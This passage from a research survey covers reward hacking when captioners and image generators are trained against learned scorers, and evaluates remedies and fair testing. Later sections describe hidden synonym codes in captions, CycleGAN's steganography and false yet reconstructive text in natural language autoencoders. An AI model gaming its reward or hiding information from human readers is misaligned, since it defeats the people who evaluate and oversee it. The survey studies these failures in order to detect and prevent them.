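A variance is never negative, so the average score can't fall. Quality also rises at first, while the captions still differ a lot in quality. Once the captions are all about equally good, Var(Q) is close to zero and the covariance determines whether quality rises or falls. If the remaining ways to raise the score lower quality slightly, the covariance is negative, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Real training changes all captions through shared weights, so it follows this path only roughly.

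*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in an image generator trained to maximise only the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt. The table gives the change in four scores and how often each score matches people's choice of picture.

| Score | Agreement with people | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
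| CLIP (the reward) | 60.3% | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

ICT measures how well the picture fits the prompt, while HPS and HP predict which pictures people like. The pictures therefore probably followed their prompts better but looked worse. Even the two scores that agree best with people moved in opposite directions, so quality involves more than either one measures.

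Ba and colleagues suggest that scores that agree less with people are easier to exploit. By that standard, a reconstruction reward is weak, because Bahng and colleagues' raw similarity score agreed with recorded caption preferences in about 60% of pairs. CLIP agrees with people roughly as often here, though Bahng and colleagues compared captions instead of pictures.

Another cause, according to Ba and colleagues, is that the highest score reachable without exploiting the reward differs between inputs. They estimated the range of scores for 20 prompts, using 50 pictures for each, and found that the upper limits varied. Many methods minimise C − R with the same constant C for every prompt, which pushes all prompts towards the same target. The constant has no effect on the gradient of that loss, so the harm comes from continuing to push after a prompt has reached its limit. GRPO has no shared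 target, but it also keeps pushing, because its normalisation gives full-size advantages even when the captions are all about as good as they can be and differ almost only in error.

### Three cups, drawn as four

Suppose a photograph shows three white cups on a wooden table. One caption gives the number, and the generator draws four cups. A vaguer caption leaves the number out, and the generator happens to draw three.

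| Caption | Quality | Error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three white cups on a wooden table" | 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.62 |
| "White cups on a wooden table" | 0.65 | +0.07 | 0.72 |

GRPO uses only the last column. If these two captions form the group, the better one gets an advantage of −1 and the vaguer one gets +1, so the update trains the captioner to leave out counts.

One such update does little damage if the extra cup was an accident. With other photographs and starting noise, the caption with the number will sometimes score higher, so the errors will partly cancel out. They won't if the generator is systematically worse when a caption includes a number. Suppose it draws three cups in 40% of pictures when the caption says "three", but in 50% when the caption just says "cups", because cups in its training images often came in threes. If pictures with the right number score 0.72 and the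 others 0.62, the average is 0.66 for the exact caption and 0.67 for the vague one. Over thousands of photographs, that gap of 0.01 is enough to push the captioner towards vagueness.

In CycleCap, by contrast, Krestenitis and colleagues trained with Stable Diffusion 3, and the 7B captioner's score for the number of objects rose by more than 4 points. Either the generator must have drawn the right number often enough, or the training prompt encouraged counting for other reasons. The failure in the cup example is possible, but its size depends on the generator.

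### Where the captioner can find errors to exploit

The score can rise most directly when the model exploits flaws that the similarity measure misses. Rodriguez and colleagues observed this in a reconstruction loop when their model shrank its SVG drawings. For loops that use a caption and an image generator, it is mainly a prediction. DreamSim gives little weight to the background when the foregrounds match, so a captioner could become careless about backgrounds without losing much reward. CycleCap's poor results with LPIPS don't show this kind of exploitation, since noise in the reward would also explain them.

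The captioner could also learn wording that suits one generator. If "sharp focus, natural light" makes Stable Diffusion 3 produce more realistic photographs, adding the phrase to every caption would raise the reward without adding information about the particular image. This is also a prediction, and it can't explain CycleCap's gains on benchmarks that don't use a generator. But researchers have observed captioners adapting their wording to other learned scorers, for example by using the stock phrases that Dzabraev and colleagues had to ban.

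Plausible invented details are harder to detect because they can make the redrawn picture more accurate. If the cups stand in warm light, a caption that places them "in a sunlit café" may produce the right light and a fitting background, even though the photograph shows no café. CycleCap's sample captions contain such guesses, but Krestenitis and colleagues did not measure whether the reward caused them. The clearest fall in precision was in CapRL++, under a different reward.

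The evidence for padding is also only partial. Captions grew longer under Unified-GRPO, but the extra length may have been useful detail. The redundant shapes in *RefineSVG* are a clearer case, but they come from a loop that uses a renderer. With captions, repetition might even raise the reward directly, since a generator that sometimes leaves out the cups may do so less often if the caption mentions them three times, but this is a prediction.

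### CLIP as a caption reward in 2022

An early experiment shows how far a captioner's wording can drift. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho and colleagues (2022) first trained a captioner on COCO's reference captions, then used CLIP to reward captions that matched their images. The reward, CLIP-S, is 2.5 times the cosine between the image and caption embeddings, with negative values set to zero. For the policy gradient, they compared the reward for a caption found by beam search with the reward for one built from the most probable word at each step.

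| Training | CLIP-S | CIDEr | Correct image retrieved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference captions only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CLIP-S reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP-S and CIDEr rewards | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIP-S and grammar rewards | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

The CLIP reward nearly doubled retrieval accuracy, but the captions became ungrammatical. One caption, for an image of aeroplanes at a terminal, ends "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Cho and colleagues explain that nothing in CLIP's training teaches it grammar. A string of relevant words can therefore score as high as a grammatical sentence, or higher.

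The captions did contain more information about the images. They included 20.8% of the words that annotators had used to describe the background, up from 11.6%. In the earlier equation, one part of quality rose while another fell sharply. CIDEr slightly exaggerates the decline because it gives no credit for correct details that are missing from the references.

To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues made bad captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in the reference captions. They fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder with an added classifier that estimates the probability g that a caption c is grammatical, then used this reward:

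R(I, c) = 2 · CLIP-S(I, c) + g(c)

This recovered about 60% of the loss in CIDEr and kept about two-thirds of the gain in retrieval. Computing the reward also no longer required reference captions, though preparing the scorer still did. In a test with 50 images and ten annotators per question, people preferred the resulting captions in 49.0% of comparisons and the captions from ordinary training in 41.8%. The lead was modest, and the two were practically equal on relations between objects.

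*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) reports the same word repetition and broken grammar with CLIP-S and with PAC-S, another score based on CLIP, so the problem is not limited to one captioner. It is less clear whether it would arise in a reconstruction loop, where CLIP compares two pictures and never processes the caption. But the generator can often draw a scene from a list of keywords, so the reward by itself gives the captioner little reason to write sentences. However, current captioners start from much stronger language models, and a KL penalty helps them keep their original style.

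### What happens to the pictures when the generator learns

Training the generator adds the possibility of image artefacts, which a fixed generator can't learn to produce. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with Janus-Pro, one of the models that Yan and colleagues trained with a reconstruction reward. They trained the 1B version for about 3,000 steps with each of these rewards:

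- HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which pictures people prefer.
- GDino, which uses an object detector to check for the requested objects.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- HPS and GDino together.

Training with HPS as the reward produced striking backgrounds and oversaturated colours, but the objects matched the prompt less well. The model's other scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The GDino and ORM rewards led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Under every reward, the pictures also contained structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

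Combining HPS with GDino made training more stable, but the colours stayed oversaturated because HPS still dominated the gains. More importantly, combining scorers can only correct errors that they don't share, and neither of these reliably penalises a malformed object. The picture of a bent racket can have attractive colours and still contain something that the detector recognises as a racket.

Hong and colleagues tested the scorers directly on 202 pairs of pictures. In each pair, people had judged that one picture had artefacts and the other had none. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

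| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS was barely better than guessing, and GDino and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score. MANIQA, a measure of image quality, scored 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

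ArtifactReward, a scorer introduced in the paper, is computed by prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The model's weights stay the same, but a program improves the wording of the question by testing it on about 200 labelled pictures, using a language model to analyse the mistakes, and keeping the best revisions. This tuning gave ArtifactReward an advantage over the other scorers in the test on pairs.

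The next table shows how it changed the training of the larger 7B Janus-Pro. The scores are from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures, and are shown here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Appearance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 46.9 |
| HPS | 41.6 | 47.5 | 65.3 | 45.1 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 42.6 | 66.1 | 58.2 | 48.8 |
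| HPS and GDino | 47.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 51.6 |
| HPS, GDino and ArtifactReward | 47.8 | 64.7 | 58.8 | 52.3 |

Training with HPS alone made the 7B model worse overall, even though its pictures scored much higher for appearance. The same reward raised the 1B model's overall score from 27.8 to 35.9, despite the visible artefacts. This fits the earlier equation, since the weaker model still had a lot of room to improve, while for the stronger model, more of the reward it could still gain was error.

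ArtifactReward raised realism by 18.6 points when added to HPS and by 7.7 when added to the combined reward. Part of the appearance gain disappeared, probably because the colours became less intense. The overall score rose only 0.7 points above that of HPS and GDino together, so those two rewards had already produced much of the improvement on this benchmark.

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the same kind of failure in human ratings. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore, another predictor of human preferences. PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82, yet people rated the trained model's image quality below the original's. The way a generator samples pictures during training can add to the problem. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which too much randomness in sampling left noise that scorers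 may rate as if it were fine texture.

None of these experiments trained a generator to reconstruct an image from a caption. The closest evidence of this problem in a reconstruction loop comes from CyCLeGen, which included HPSv2 in its reward and ended with a higher HPSv2 score but a worse FID. It is reasonable to expect artefacts of this kind from a loop that uses only CLIP or DINO similarity, because the embeddings of a normal racket and a bent one may be nearly the same.

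### Matching remedies to failures

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Large changes from the original model | Blocks real improvements too |
| Length term | Padding | Discourages true details that earn no reward |
| Several scorers | Errors that the scorers don't share | More computation, and weights to choose |
| Adversarially updated reward | Artefacts that distinguish generated pictures from good ones | Reference pictures and a second model to train |
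| Check against the base model | Known kinds of deterioration | Extra outputs and a judge |
| Retraining the scorer | Mistakes the current model makes | A reliable way to label those mistakes |

A KL penalty restrains improvements and errors alike. In the idealised version of training, a penalty of weight β leads to the same distribution as stopping unpenalised training at t = 1/β. A stronger penalty is therefore like stopping earlier, which helps only if quality would otherwise have passed its peak. Mao and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. In the table, text accuracy is how well software can read the requested words in the picture.

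| Training | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO, one reward per run | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO with both rewards combined | 21.60 | 0.91 |
| Adv-GRPO | 22.78 | 0.91 |

The penalty removed seven-eighths of the gain in PickScore and a third of the gain in text accuracy. Some of the lost PickScore gain was probably error in the score, so not all of the loss was harmful. Mao and colleagues say that the pictures also looked worse and that the right weight for the penalty is hard to find, because a large weight stops the model from learning and a small one doesn't prevent reward hacking.

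A length penalty addresses padding more directly. Suppose each token lowers the reward by 0.0001. A hundred tokens of filler then lower it by 0.01, while a 20-token description that raises the similarity by 0.01 still adds 0.008 to the reward. But a correct 20-token transcription of a shop sign that the generator can't draw lowers the reward by 0.002. CapRL++ avoids this by penalizing only extremely long captions.

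### When several scorers help

If two scorers make independent errors of the same size, averaging their scores halves the variance of the error, but any error they share remains. Choosing the weights is also difficult. In Cho and colleagues' captioning work, adding CIDEr to the CLIP reward kept the grammar intact but cut the gain in retrieval from 20.7 points to 2.6. In Mao and colleagues' combined run, text accuracy reached 0.91, while PickScore ended slightly below the original model's.

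Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, had more success by choosing scorers for specific failures. They started with a preference model trained on about 5 million human votes and added two scores. The faithfulness score is the share of requested details that a vision-language model finds in the picture, and the constraint score penalises unwanted additions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained generator won against the original FLUX.2-dev, according to two judges. 50% means no difference.

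| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| The same, with hack detectors as a veto | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| The same, with hack detectors as an added reward | 52.6 | 47.3 |
| Average of the third and fourth models' weights | 66.0 | 57.2 |

With the preference reward alone, the pictures increasingly omitted requested content. Adding a reward for faithfulness largely corrected this but led to a new exploit. When asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also drew a solid toy horse, which made the toy easier to recognise. The constraint score discouraged such additions. Ban and colleagues applied it only to prompts that called for strict adherence, because on other prompts it removed background detail that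 users would have welcomed.

These gains took a lot of computation. Gemini models turned 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 questions on faithfulness and 26,000 on constraints, and a 27B model answered them about the images generated during training.

### Comparing the output with the base model's

Ban and colleagues also studied 205 cases in which their trained generator had failed. It repeatedly added garbled text that nobody had requested, or produced photographic realism where the prompt asked for an illustration. A judge can detect garbled text from one picture. To detect the change in style, it compares the new picture with one that the frozen base model generated from the same prompt, sees the two in both orders, and picks the more photographic one.

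The detectors' results serve as a veto on the preference reward. The method standardises each reward before combining them, so a picture with an above-average preference score has a positive value z. If a detector finds a problem, a positive z becomes 0, while a negative z stays as it is. A picture with z = 1.2 and garbled text therefore gets 0 for preference, and a clean picture gets no bonus. Adding the detectors' verdicts as a reward worked much worse, with a win rate of 52.6% compared with 63.5% for the veto. The added reward gives the generator another score to optimise, which it can raise by passing the detectors' checks instead of drawing a better picture.

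The veto did not improve the overall result, however. The generator trained with it clearly lost to the base model on 234 of 1,000 prompts, compared with 204 without it, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. It did better on text and faithfulness and worse elsewhere. Averaging the two models' weights gave the best win rate, though the lead over the model without detectors was within the margin of error. Each result comes from a single training run.

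The same comparison could work for captions. A judge could compare the old and new captions with the photograph and decide which makes more unsupported claims. If the new caption does, the program would cancel any positive advantage it received. This would target inventions like the café, but only as reliably as the judge can recognise them.

### Updating the scorer during training

A fixed scorer keeps the same weaknesses throughout training, so the model has plenty of time to find them. Adv-GRPO, Mao and colleagues' method, changes the scorer as the generator learns. When generated pictures start to score higher than a set of good reference pictures, the program treats this as a sign of hacking and trains the scorer to tell the two sets apart:

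L = −E[log R(reference)] − E[log(1 − R(generated))]

The loss falls when the scorer rates references close to 1 and generated pictures close to 0. If oversaturated colours had been raising the score, they become evidence that a picture was generated, so using them lowers the score.

Adv-GRPO kept almost all of the PickScore gain, and people preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70.0% of comparisons. Its images looked better than those of the original Stable Diffusion 3, but their image quality was somewhat lower. For the text result, Mao and colleagues didn't use adversarial training, because software that reads text can't be trained this way. They instead added a reward for CLIP similarity to a reference picture, and people preferred the result's aesthetics to Flow-GRPO's in 85.3% of comparisons.

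They also trained a small classifier on DINO's features in the same adversarial way. In 75.2% of comparisons, people preferred the aesthetics of the resulting pictures to those from a generator rewarded for plain DINO similarity to reference pictures. That plain reward is close to a reconstruction reward, so the result suggests that a reconstruction loop with a trainable generator could also benefit from adversarial training. The method needed eight reference pictures per prompt, which Qwen-Image generated, but a reconstruction loop could use the original photographs as references.

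The method does not transfer easily to captions. It would need good captions as references, so it would again depend on paired data and the annotators' style. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The scorer did worse than chance on a benchmark of preferences between answers, and when choosing among captions, it picked ones with more hallucinations. It had learned differences in length and style, since human and model captions differ in these as well as in accuracy.

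The scorer worked better when it was trained on pairs of the model's own outputs. It is a small linear layer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL model, and was first trained on web captions and altered copies of them, such as one in which a red fence became blue. For the retraining, a model wrote 16 candidates for each input, and automatic checks separated correct ones from wrong ones. CHAIR checked the captions by detecting mentions of objects that COCO's annotations don't list for the image. When used to pick the best of 16 captions, the retrained scorer reduced the CHAIR hallucination rate by 5.1 points compared with the model's most probable caption. The scorer trained on altered captions brought no improvement.

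For generated images, an object detector supplied the labels. The retrained scorer's choices passed the detector's checks 5.4 points more often than random choices did (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). The image and caption results each use the same kind of check for training and evaluation, so the caption result shows only that the captions mention fewer COCO objects that are not in the image, not that they are more accurate overall.

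The retrained scorer also did worse on benchmarks of human preferences, falling from at least 66.9% to 61.5% on VL-RewardBench. A developer who chose scorers by that benchmark would have rejected the one that selected better captions. Choosing among finished captions also puts much less optimization pressure on a scorer than training a captioner against it does. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained the captioner with DPO, pairs labelled by CHAIR lowered the hallucination rate from 44.6% to 41.4%, but randomly labelled pairs lowered it to 41.2%. The value of retraining the scorer inside a reinforcement-learning loop is therefore still unproven.

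### A test that the reward cannot influence

A fair test of a captioner uses generators, similarity measures and judges that had no part in its training. A developer could run it in these steps:

1. **Prepare the comparison before training.** Set aside ordinary photographs along with harder ones that contain text, several identical objects or conspicuous absences. Give the original and trained captioners the same detailed prompt and the same length limit, so that neither gains from extra instructions or words.

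2. **Save the captioner at regular intervals.** In Ba and colleagues' run, hardly any score had moved after 100 steps, and the decline came later. Choose the best version on one set of images and report results on another. Ban and colleagues did this with 791 outside prompts, and their best model's win rate fell from 66.0% to 60.1%.

3. **Redraw the captions with at least two new generators.** Use several seeds, and the same seeds for both captioners. If training raised the similarity by 0.06 with Stable Diffusion 3 but by only 0.01 with the new generators, most of the gain depended on wording or habits that suit Stable Diffusion 3.

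4. **Compare the pictures with new measures, image by image.** DINO is not fully independent of DreamSim, which contains a version of it, so questions about the redrawn picture are a useful addition. Ba and colleagues count how often every measure improves on the same picture and how often every measure gets worse. If training had no effect and the measures were independent, all four would improve on about 6% of pictures. Their own method reached 17.1%. An average can hide such cases, because a large gain on one measure can outweigh losses on the others.

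5. **Check the captions without redrawing anything.** People who can see the photograph mark each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to determine. Report the number of supported claims as well as their share, since a captioner can raise the share just by saying less.

6. **Have people compare the captions blind.** They should see the photograph and both captions in random order, without knowing which captioner wrote which. Model judges can add more comparisons but shouldn't replace people. In Ban and colleagues' test of the preference reward, one judge put the trained generator level with the original and the other put it well behind. Even with 1,000 prompts, their margins of error were about 2.5 points either way, so a test on 100 images can't settle a small difference.

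The claim check in step 5 matters even when the improvement holds with every new generator. Image generators learn from similar web captions and may share associations, so adding "in a sunlit café" to a caption could improve the lighting in all of their pictures. Only someone who compares the caption with the photograph would notice that the photograph shows no café.

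## Information hidden in the text

Someone who compares a caption with its photograph can notice an invented café, but a caption may also carry information that no reader notices. Suppose a captioner writes "next to" when a car is gold and "beside" when it is blue. Both sentences look normal, but a generator that has learned the pattern can draw the car in the right colour. Such a hidden code is called steganography, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

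A reconstruction reward reinforces a code hidden in the caption y because y affects the score Sim(x, G(y)) only through the image the generator produces. If the wording makes the generator produce a gold car, the reward is the same whether or not those words mean "gold" to a person.

### A colour code made of synonyms

Suppose every photograph shows a car by a stop sign, the car has one of four colours, and the captioner never names the colour.

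| Caption | Colour the generator draws |
|---|---|
| "A car next to a stop sign" | Gold |
| "A car beside a stop sign" | Blue |
| "An automobile next to a stop sign" | Red |
| "An automobile beside a stop sign" | White |

All four captions mean the same thing to a reader. Each choice between two synonyms carries one bit, so two choices distinguish four colours. A caption with twenty such choices could distinguish about a million alternatives (2²⁰). Word order could encode the colour just as well, with "a car next to a stop sign" for gold and "a stop sign next to a car" for blue.

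A code like this can start by chance. Suppose half the cars are gold and half are blue, and a redrawn picture scores 0.7 with the right colour and 0.5 with the wrong one. If the generator picks colours at random, the average score is 0.6. Now suppose it happens to draw gold 55% of the time after "next to" and 45% of the time after "beside". For a gold car, "next to" scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.61 on average, and "beside" scores 0.59. For a blue car, the averages are reversed, so the captioner learns to prefer "next to" for gold cars and "beside" for blue ones.

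If the generator is also being trained, it now receives "next to" mostly with gold cars, so it learns to draw gold more often after those words. Once the rates reach 75% and 25%, the two wordings earn rewards of 0.65 and 0.55, and the larger gap speeds up the captioner's learning. When the code is complete, the average reward is 0.7.

Writing "gold" would earn the same 0.7, and it is much easier to learn than a code if the generator already responds to the word. A code is more useful when a length limit leaves no room for the word, or when no short phrase describes the detail, such as the exact outline of a cloud.

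### What the decoder receives and learns

When the generator is frozen, as in CycleCap, its response to each wording never changes, so the captioner can't establish a new convention with it. The captioner can only use associations the generator already has. For example, if "automobile" mostly accompanied pictures of old cars in the generator's training data, the captioner may raise its reward by writing "automobile" for an old car, without stating the car's age.

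Training the generator as well removes this limit. The two models can then learn any convention that improves the reconstruction, including one not found in human text.

If a decoder also receives the captioner's hidden states, as UniWorld's does in Unified-GRPO, those states could carry the colour, so the caption may not need to contain a code for it.

### CycleGAN's hidden photographs

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a hidden code between two jointly trained networks, in pictures instead of text. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and the other, G, turned maps into photographs. CycleGAN's penalty for an inaccurate round trip was:

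‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

A map leaves out roof colours and tree positions, so the same map can match many different photographs. Yet G's reconstructions were almost identical to the original photographs, even for photographs outside the training set. In one example, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as solid grey, but G reproduced the dots precisely.

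Chu and colleagues exposed the signal by increasing the local contrast of the generated maps. Areas that had looked empty contained fine variations, which a real map did not show to the same extent. When they added random noise to the maps, noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels on the 256-level brightness scale changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, so most of the information was in faint, very fine detail. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some of that detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

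Changes to the signal could also be combined. The researchers edited a tree into a field at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced both trees. Adding one of these changes to a different map didn't reliably produce a tree, so the signal depended on the rest of the picture.

Chu and colleagues connect this to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network produce a very different output. They adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary map y to minimise ‖G(y) − x*‖, where x* was a photograph of their choice. An almost invisible change was enough to make G produce that photograph. Training F minimises nearly the same quantity, so F learns to make adversarial maps. G is trained as well, and as training went on, smaller changes to the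 map were enough to make it produce a convincing result.

They suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, so that the networks would not need to hide it, but left this for future work. A captioner has less room to hide information. F could adjust every pixel of the map using exact gradients through G, whereas a captioner chooses from a limited vocabulary and, with a policy gradient, learns from one number per caption. But a caption also leaves out most of the photograph, so the incentive to hide information is the same.

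### When speakers and listeners drift away from English

Text can also lose its normal grammar or meaning when one model writes it and another model's success determines the reward. Researchers call this language drift, and unlike the synonym code, it is often visible.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) treated translation as a game between two pretrained models. One translated French into English, and the other translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, and the English drifted away from normal English. Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela tested a language-model term, which favours likely English sentences, and a visual term, which favours sentences that match an image. Using both worked best. A language model can preserve grammar, but a grammatical sentence may still have the wrong meaning, which the image helps to correct.

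Yuchen Lu and colleagues tried a remedy without either term in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020). They copied a pretrained "student" model to make a "teacher", trained the teacher on the task, and then trained the student to imitate the teacher's messages. Repeating this many times reduced drift and improved performance in both a simple communication game and the translation game. This probably works because the teacher's newly acquired odd habits are harder to imitate than regular language.

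In an experiment closer to captioning, also from 2020, Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olga Tieleman had a speaker describe an image so that a listener could pick it out from others. Their most successful method for communicating with people left the language model unchanged and trained only a second component to choose among sentences sampled from the model. This keeps every message fluent but would not rule out a synonym code, because the choice between "next to" and "beside" could still carry hidden information.

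### Describing activations instead of images

The closest measured case of readable text trained by reconstruction comes from Anthropic, and its inputs are activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes at one of its layers while processing a token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor, AR, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

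L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

The verbaliser corresponds to the captioner, and the reconstructor to a jointly trained generator. The verbaliser writes several texts for each activation h, and each text z receives a reward based on −‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The versions for open models use GRPO to update the verbaliser from these rewards. In the same step, the reconstructor learns from the same texts by supervised regression. The objective does not require the text to be readable or true.

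The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the reconstructor always predicts the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs perfectly. They first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The text's readability depends on starting from the summaries. In early experiments without them, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though FVE rose.

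To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the texts before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or summarising the text in two or three sentences reduced FVE substantially, but these changes also remove information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code. The researchers concluded that there was little sign of steganography, but they expected enough optimisation to produce it eventually.

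Despite this result, many claims in the texts were false. Claims about the general theme of the passage the language model was processing were correct 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people or things and 24% for claims about specific details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while writing quality fell steadily. That decline may be partly due to a logarithm the researchers applied to the reward. In informal tests, removing it slowed training but gave clearly better writing at the same FVE.

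The texts can still be useful. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the texts and less than 3% without them. Anthropic recommends reading the texts for recurring themes and checking the findings by other methods.

### Accurate reconstruction from false text

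A high reconstruction score shows that the text helps the reconstructor, but not that it is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example by Slava Chalnev, whose similar system picked the right activation out of 1,000 from its description 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

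Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this directly on Qwen2.5-7B in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained one verbaliser on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

| Starting summaries | FVE after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
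| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, although more than 99% of the second version's claims were implausible. Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and a version trained to write only the paragraph about that word reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims may have formed a code, varying with the passage in a regular way so that the reconstructor could learn what each kind of falsehood indicated.

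Training did remove text that didn't help the decoder. When every starting summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 updates. Summaries had a limit of 150 tokens, so a sentence repeated in every summary took up space that more informative words could use. A length limit may therefore discourage padding in captions, but it won't remove a falsehood that helps the decoder.

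Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained verbalisers for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found that the rate of false claims stayed flat for Claude models. The two groups used different models and judges, so the rise may not be universal, but neither group found that better reconstruction made the text more truthful.

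The strongest evidence of a code in text comes from Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. He used short synthetic texts made by filling the slots of a template, so a program knew exactly which facts each activation could contain. To find out whether the reconstruction depended on a claim c, he replaced it with a false alternative, or with another value if it was already false, and measured the loss:

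Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Here r measures how good the reconstruction is. If changing a false claim makes the reconstruction worse, the reconstructor is using the false wording as a signal. This happened in all five standard training runs. In one case, the verbaliser used a slot that the language model had not yet reached, so the activation could not have contained the slot's value. The words in that slot carried information about something else.

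Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbaliser's outputs. On the slots with codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The new reconstructor still depended on the true claims, so it was not simply worse at the task. The false wording carried information only between the two models that had trained together.

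These codes arose in small models and artificial texts. Dingeto found a different problem when he audited Anthropic's released verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the reconstruction score came from the gist, and only about 2% of the specific claims affected it, though his test probably misses some.

### Changing what the reward measures

The most direct repair is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each text with the passage it described and give it a score s from 1 to 9. They added this term to the reconstruction reward:

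0.0213 · (s − 5) / 4

The accuracy term ranged from −0.0213 to +0.0213 and accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the texts became vague. For a passage about a Korean language programme with prizes of Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbaliser named the wrong universities, while the one trained with the penalty wrote "likely university setting". Adding the accuracy term only for the last 50 updates, after 500 without it, made the claims substantially more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness. The main drawback was that the verbaliser became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

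A captioning loop could use the same approach, with a judge that compares the caption with the photograph. The judge needs no reference captions, but it is another scorer whose mistakes the captioner can exploit.

Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task. The usual reconstructor predicts a single activation, so a text gets no reward for ruling out possibilities if the average of the rest is unchanged. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The word "horizontal" rules out two directions, but left and right still average to zero, so the best prediction is no better than before.

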